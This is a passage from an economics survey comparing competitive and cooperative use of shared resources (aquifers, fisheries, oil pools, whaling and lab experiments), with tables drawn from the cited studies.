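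Suppose one firm pays 0.01 per unit of fish. If the stock falls to 2.75, the other firm still has a reason to let it recover, so it holds back some of its output. This raises the price, and the high-cost firm earns about 2 percent more than when both firms sell as if the supply were unlimited. The high-cost firm therefore wants to cut a larger stock to 2.75 immediately, which the model allows. From there, the two firms gradually fish the stock down to about 1, far below both benchmarks.

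This extreme sensitivity applies only to large stocks. If the stock starts at 2, it ends up at 1 with identical firms and at 0.995 with the unequal firms. The result also assumes that the firms' catches rise linearly with the stock just below 2.75. Benchekroun and colleagues cannot rule out other equilibria in which a large stock survives. An economist who assumes identical firms for convenience should check whether the predicted equilibrium holds when the firms differ slightly.

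### Drilling for more oil

Firms can also enlarge a reserve. *Optimal drilling efforts and industry structure* (Feichtinger, Lambertini and colleagues, 2024) compares firms that each have a private pool with firms that share one. In both cases, firms pay for drilling that increases the available oil, with diminishing returns. Buyers spend the same total amount whatever the price. Each firm commits at the start to a schedule for drilling and sales.

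In the long run, total drilling effort is √(G(n − 1)) − n when n firms have private pools and √(G(n − 1)/n) − 1 when they share one. G rises with buyers' spending and drilling productivity, and falls with drilling costs and the discount rate. The table uses the study's example, in which G is 12.5.

| Number of firms | Total effort, private pools | Total effort, shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.50 |
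| 4 | 2.12 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 2.16 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| 11 | 0.18 | 2.37 |

As the number of firms grows, each has less market power and so earns more from selling an extra barrel, whether the firms share a pool or have private ones. In a shared pool, total effort therefore keeps rising. With private pools, each firm's pool also gets smaller, which makes drilling less productive, so total effort peaks at four firms and no firm drills when there are 12 or more.

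A monopolist does not drill either, because its revenue is the same however much it sells. The same is true of a cartel, so any drilling is excessive if the benchmark counts only benefits to the firms. If it also counts benefits to consumers, the best effort for a shared pool is 2.54, which is more than any number of competing firms would choose.

Feichtinger and colleagues could solve the model only for firms that commit to schedules. If firms could instead respond to the stock, each would expect its rivals to pump some of the oil it added to a shared pool, so it would probably drill less than the table suggests.

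## How large is the gap in real aquifers and fisheries and in experiments?

Estimates for real resources range from almost nothing to about half of users' profits. In a model of a Spanish aquifer, two identical farmers would earn 37 percent more by cooperating than in the Nash equilibrium. In the North Carolina shrimp fishery, better timing could raise profits by up to 49 percent. The gap also depends on the benchmark. If the two farmers differ in patience, the gap in remaining water is almost twice as large when measured against a binding joint plan as when measured against one they can revise.

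### Is a large aquifer worth managing?

In 1980, Gisser and Sánchez compared pumping by competing farmers with the pumping a planner would choose. They concluded that the difference is negligible if the aquifer can store enough water, and illustrated this with figures for the Pecos River Basin in New Mexico. If they were right, regulating a large aquifer would not be worth the cost. Chukaeva and colleagues describe the debate that followed.

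In these models, much of the harm farmers do each other comes from the extra cost of lifting water from deeper down. Each unit pumped lowers the level of a large aquifer very little, so the harm is small.

Later authors pointed out that the competing farmers in Gisser and Sánchez's model are myopic. Each pumps until the last unit of water is worth only what it costs to lift today, ignoring the effect on the stock. In 1989, Negri used a differential game to model farmers who look ahead. If they commit to fixed pumping schedules, each still ignores how his pumping raises the others' costs. If they respond to the water level, they also have a reason to pump before their neighbours do, and the aquifer ends up lower than under fixed schedules.

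The table shows results for two identical farmers under each assumption, using Chukaeva and colleagues' model and figures for the Western La Mancha aquifer in Spain. Profits are present values.

| Farmers' behaviour | Initial pumping (million m³ a year) | Long-run stock (million m³) | Total profits (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 3,430 | 71,200 | 154 |
| Respond to the water level (Markov-perfect) | 2,310 | 72,500 | 225 |
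| Fixed schedules (open-loop) | 1,620 | 74,800 | 277 |
| Joint plan | 730 | 78,400 | 307 |

Myopic farmers do the most damage, so assuming strategic farmers instead narrows the gap. The criticism therefore gives no reason to think that Gisser and Sánchez underestimated the gain from management.

The size of the aquifer matters much more. If La Mancha could store ten times as much water, with the same demand, recharge and initial pumping cost, each unit pumped would raise future costs by a tenth as much. A joint plan would then raise strategic farmers' profits by 2 percent instead of 37, and myopic farmers' profits by 8 percent instead of 100. Most later studies with strategic farmers also found that the gap is smaller in large aquifers.

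Counting more kinds of losses in the benchmark can reverse the conclusion. In 2011, Esteban and Albiac included the damage that falling water tables do to connected ecosystems, and argued that management is preferable even for large aquifers. The choice of whether to count consumers in the oil market similarly changes whose losses are included.

### Two farmers in La Mancha

The Western La Mancha aquifer covers about 5,000 square kilometres, and up to 92 percent of the water taken from it irrigates crops. Droughts and mismanagement lowered the water table in the late twentieth century and badly affected the wetlands of a nearby biosphere reserve.

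Chukaeva and colleagues model two farmers, each of whom can also stand for a group. Farmer i pumps gᵢ a year and earns

(aᵢ/bᵢ)gᵢ − gᵢ²/(2bᵢ) − (zᵢ − cG)gᵢ

where G is the stock of water. The first two terms are his revenue from the water, which rises more slowly the more he uses. The last term is his pumping cost, which rises as the stock falls. The stock changes at the rate

dG/dt = 360 − (1 − γ₁)g₁ − (1 − γ₂)g₂

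in millions of cubic metres a year. Rain adds 360, and the fraction γᵢ of farmer i's irrigation water seeps back into the ground. In the basic case, γ is 20 percent, both farmers discount at 5 percent, and the stock starts at 80,960 million cubic metres.

In the long run, the joint plan leaves 5,895 million cubic metres more water than the Markov-perfect equilibrium. That is only 7.5 percent of the stock, although farmers in the equilibrium at first pump 3.2 times as fast as under the plan. The gap looks small as a percentage because both paths leave most of the water underground, where it becomes too expensive to lift. The stock falls by 8,500 million cubic metres in the equilibrium and by 2,600 million under the plan.

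Chukaeva and colleagues then vary one characteristic at a time. The table shows the largest difference they consider for each characteristic. A negative gain means the farmer earns less under the joint plan than in equilibrium.

| How the second farmer differs | Gap in long-run stock (million m³) | Total gain from cooperating (million euros) | First farmer's gain | Second farmer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
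| No difference | 5,895 | 82.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| Has one sixth of total water demand | 4,794 | 57.2 | 65.1 | −7.9 |
| Discounts at 9 percent | 4,187 | 54.2 | 43.2 | 11.0 |
| 5 percent of his water seeps back | 5,947 | 79.6 | 41.4 | 38.1 |
| Has less productive land, and the first farmer more productive land | 5,960 | 86.2 | 109.9 | −23.7 |
| Has a maximum pumping cost 3 percent lower | 5,895 | 93.6 | −26.7 | 120.2 |

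The small farmer loses from cooperating because he gains the most when there is no agreement. In equilibrium he pumps 30 percent of the water over the first 20 years, since most of the extra cost he causes falls on his larger neighbour. Under the joint plan he pumps a sixth, in line with his demand. Cooperation cuts his pumping by 63 percent and his neighbour's by 21 percent.

When the farmers differ in productivity or cost, the joint plan allocates the water to whoever can earn the most from it. Over the first 20 years, the farmer with poorer land pumps 2,400 million cubic metres under the plan, compared with 8,000 million in equilibrium.

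The 3 percent cost advantage has such a large effect because it is measured against the cost of lifting water from a nearly empty aquifer. At the initial water level, it cuts the second farmer's cost by 80 percent, from about 10,000 to 2,000 euros per million cubic metres.

In all three cases where one farmer loses from cooperating, the other gains more, so the gainer could pay the loser enough to make cooperation worthwhile for both. Chukaeva and colleagues warn that subsidizing some farmers' pumping could make cooperation harder, because farmers without the subsidy would lose from the joint plan.

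The farmers' joint plan maximizes the sum of their profits, which is a reasonable benchmark if they discount equally and can pay each other. For identical farmers, a different joint plan would have little effect on the long-run stock. Even giving all the water to one farmer would widen the gap only from 5,900 to 7,400 million cubic metres.

### Does a difference in patience narrow the gap?

Raising the second farmer's discount rate from 5 to 9 percent cuts the stock gap by 29 percent and the total gain from cooperating by 34 percent. Chukaeva and colleagues conclude that differences in patience make non-cooperation less inefficient, even when the farmers also differ in land, productivity or cost.

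When the second farmer becomes more impatient, the gap narrows, mainly because the joint plan conserves less water. The long-run stock falls by 2.4 percent under the plan, where both farmers pump more. It falls by only 0.2 percent in equilibrium because the patient farmer pumps less, which partly offsets his neighbour's extra pumping.

The joint plan in the study is a time-consistent rule that gives the farmers equal weights at every date and assumes they cannot bind themselves to a future plan. The table compares it with two other cases from the same model, one with a binding plan and one in which both farmers discount at 7 percent.

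| Farmers' discount rates | Joint plan | Long-run stock in equilibrium (million m³) | Long-run stock under the plan (million m³) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | Time-consistent | 72,500 | 78,400 | 5,900 |
| 5% and 9% | Time-consistent | 72,330 | 76,520 | 4,190 |
| 7% and 7% | Time-consistent | 72,320 | 76,340 | 4,020 |
| 5% and 9% | Binding | 72,330 | 79,870 | 7,540 |

The gap is almost the same when both farmers discount at 7 percent as when one discounts at 5 percent and the other at 9. A higher average discount rate therefore narrows the gap, while a difference between the farmers' rates has little effect.

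With a binding plan as the benchmark, the difference in patience widens the stock gap instead of narrowing it. With equal weights, the impatient farmer would stop pumping after about nine years, because his later profits count for less and less in the total. From then on, the plan would manage the aquifer for the patient farmer alone. The impatient farmer would reject these terms, but giving him a higher weight would only make him stop later. The aquifer would still settle at the same level, as long as the patient farmer has some weight.

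### Shrimp caught too early in the season

Huang and Smith (2014), in *The dynamic efficiency costs of common-pool resource exploitation*, estimated the gap from fishermen's actual decisions. They had six years of records showing when each vessel in the North Carolina shrimp fishery went out, what it caught, what equipment it used and what price the catch fetched. They also tracked the weather, fuel prices and fishery closures.

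In Huang and Smith's model, each fisherman repeatedly decides whether to fish. The others crowd the fishing grounds today and leave fewer shrimp for later. To keep the game manageable, Huang and Smith assumed that only the total number of vessels matters to him, not which ones they are. They estimated the profits that would best explain the fishermen's choices, then compared the actual pattern of fishing with the best pattern a planner could achieve by controlling how many vessels fish at each time.

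The fishermen fished more than was optimal early in the season, although shrimp left in the water grow and sell for higher prices later. According to Duke Today (2014), better management could raise annual revenue by 20 percent in some cases and average profits by up to 49 percent under perfect conditions. UConn Today's *Fisheries Management Study Casts Aside Conventional Wisdom* (2014) reports that the traditional policy of seasonal closures raised revenue by only 2 percent.

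An earlier version of the work, Huang's thesis *Three Essays on Analyses of Marine Resources Management with Micro-data* (2009), gave lower losses of 17 percent of annual revenue and 31 percent of the fishery's rent, before deducting the cost of capital. Both versions found too much fishing, but their estimates of the loss differ, so its size is uncertain.

Crowding partly offsets early overfishing because it lowers current profits, so some boats stay in port and more shrimp survive to grow. A policy that relieved crowding without limiting the catch could therefore make early overfishing worse. Annual quotas for individual fishermen may not help, because a fisherman can still use up his quota at the start of the season.

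Choosing a different Pareto benchmark would probably not change the main conclusion. The gains are monetary, and the planner in the thesis version uses transferable fishing permits, so those who give up early trips could receive compensation. Differences in patience also matter little when the wait is only a few months.

If the catch affects prices, including consumers' gains and losses could change the estimated gap. Önal, McCarl and colleagues (1991) let prices respond to the catch in a study of a similar fishery, *A Bioeconomic Analysis of the Texas Shrimp Fishery and Its Optimal Management*. They also found substantial excess fishing in spring and early summer, especially in bays and shallow waters, and concluded that reducing it would benefit both producers and consumers.

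### A century of whaling

Huang and Smith's model has a fixed group of fishermen, which is reasonable over a few seasons. Over decades, firms also enter, leave and buy ships. *Navigating the Commons* (Yun, 2025) models these decisions for American whaling between 1804 and 1909, when nobody regulated the catch.

Yun estimates that a 1 percent fall in the number of whales reduced a firm's output by about 5.2 percent for the same ships and crew. The whale stock fell by 14 percent between 1820 and 1850, which implies a 54 percent loss in productivity. The fleet's capacity grew more than sixfold over the same period, and the crowding reduced each firm's catch by another 11 percent.

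These losses compare 1850 with 1820 rather than competition with a joint plan, and a planner would also have caught whales. Yun's estimates of the best tax on each unit of harvest come closer to measuring over-extraction because they reflect the harm that an extra catch does to others. In 1880 dollars, the tax would have risen from about $150 in 1820 to $440 by 1850, then fallen to about $40 by 1900 as the industry shrank.

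Even with this tax, there would have been too many ships. Yun therefore adds a yearly charge on each firm, based on its capacity and productivity. Models with a fixed group of users omit this part of the gap because they leave out the money firms spend to enter.

The benchmark counts gains to consumers and whaling firms, plus any tax revenue. If it counted only the firms' profits, as a cartel would, the optimal catch would probably be lower and the historical catch would look more excessive.

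### Pairs of players in a laboratory

Researchers in the field have to estimate what users want, but in a laboratory they can set the payoffs themselves and so calculate the Nash and cooperative predictions exactly. *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game* did this with 67 pairs of players in Montreal.

Both players drew on a stock that grew by 7 percent a second. A player who extracted at rate q earned q − q²/2 per second, which is highest when q is 1. Players set their rates with a slider and could see the stock and each other's extraction change in real time. The discount rate was 0.5 percent a second. Each game lasted up to four minutes, and the payoff included what the players would have earned by keeping their final rates forever, taking into account that the stock could run out.

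Before playing, everyone had to show that they could raise, hold and lower a stock on their own. The experimenters dismissed the 25 people who failed. The rest played ten games, the last six for pay. Some pairs always started with a stock of 7 and others with 14.

In the linear Markov-perfect equilibrium, the players let the stock grow to 28.6, where each can extract at the ideal rate of 1 forever. The joint plan reaches the same stock faster. At a stock of 14, each player would extract 0.34 in equilibrium and only 0.016 under the plan, an extraction ratio of 21. Yet the plan would raise their payoffs by only about 1 percent, because the players are patient and eventually extract at the ideal rate on both paths.

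The game also has nonlinear equilibria that settle at lower stocks, such as 20 or 11.5. At 11.5, the players' long-run earnings per second are about a third lower than at 28.6.

The table shows how the pairs had done by the end of the last game.

| Final stock | Pairs that started with 7 | Pairs that started with 14 |
|---|---|---|
| High enough for each player to extract 1 forever | 13 | 12 |
| Lower, but above zero | 14 | 19 |
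| Zero | 6 | 3 |

Of the 67 pairs, 25 reached a stock at least as high as the linear equilibrium and the joint plan predict. Among pairs that settled on a steady extraction rate, the average total in each paid game was between 1.2 and 1.6, compared with the ideal of 2.

Many players did not follow a simple Markov strategy, which depends only on the stock. About half of the estimated strategies responded to the other player's recent extraction, and 14 percent did not depend on the stock. Players in this 14 percent typically extracted little or nothing for a while, then switched to a steady rate. This rule of thumb resembles the joint plan, and it worked well. Where players who used it settled on a steady rate, the pair's total extraction averaged 1.7, compared with 1.3 for linear strategies and 1.4 for nonlinear ones.

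A higher starting stock improved the results of the more aggressive pairs but made no difference to pairs that already did well. Changing the players' initial extraction rates had no measurable effect. The experimenters suggest that letting a depleted stock recover before opening it to users may improve their behaviour.

The target stays at 28.6 under every Pareto optimum that gives weight to both players. Each player's earnings peak at an extraction rate of 1, so every such plan eventually lets both players extract at that rate. The experiment is therefore clear evidence that many pairs let the stock settle too low. It is weaker evidence about whether the successful pairs were cooperating, because the best Nash equilibrium leads to the same stock.

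### Players with unequal budgets

*Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games* (2026) tested whether people with more resources put more pressure on a commons. The experimenters divided 64 students at the University of Puget Sound into groups of eight. In each round, players split their tokens between a private fund, which returned 5 points per token, and a common fund. If the group put X tokens into the common fund, each of those tokens returned 23 − 0.25X points.

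In the Nash equilibrium, each of the eight players puts 8 tokens into the common fund, for a total of 64. The group would earn the most with a total of 36. The players therefore over-invest by 78 percent and earn only 40 percent of the largest possible gain from the fund, as eight herdsmen would in the pasture model.

Every group played 20 rounds with 10 tokens per player, 20 rounds with 25 per player, and 20 rounds in which half the players had 10 and half had 25. Because everyone has enough tokens to make the equilibrium investment of 8, unequal budgets should make no difference to players who care only about their own earnings.

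Total investment moved towards the Nash prediction of 64 over time. It still differed significantly from 64, but was much closer to it than to the cooperative prediction. With equal budgets, individuals also invested close to the predicted 8 on average. With unequal budgets, the richer players invested more than 8 and the poorer ones less, which lowered the poorer players' earnings by 13 percent and the richer players' only slightly.

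A dislike of inequality would have had the opposite effect, because richer players would have held back. The experimenters suggest that richer players may have felt entitled to more, or wanted to stay ahead of the others even if it meant earning less. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations. Large budgets alone do not explain the behaviour, since the same people invested less when everyone had 25 tokens.

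Using a different Pareto optimum as the benchmark could only increase the measured over-investment. No Pareto optimum puts more than 36 tokens into the common fund, because at any higher total, every player would earn more if they all cut their investments by the same percentage. Some optima use fewer tokens. For example, a plan that strongly favoured one poorer player with only 10 tokens to invest would have the others invest less so that each of his tokens earned more.

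### When users fear a collapse

The danger of sudden collapse can bring self-interested behaviour closer to cooperation. In *Time and uncertainty in resource dilemmas*, Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2014) studied a shared stock that is irreversibly damaged if it falls below a threshold. If users know the threshold in advance, the optimal plan is also a symmetric equilibrium, so the gap measured against that plan is zero and users can avoid the damage without a binding agreement. A plan that favoured some users could divide the resource differently, but the equilibrium would still protect it.

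A common-pool experiment with small-scale fishers in Thailand supports the same conclusion (Lindahl and Jarungrattanapong, 2022). Groups that faced a possible abrupt drop in the resource's regrowth rate were more likely to form cooperative agreements. This finding compares groups with one another, so it does not depend on a Pareto benchmark.
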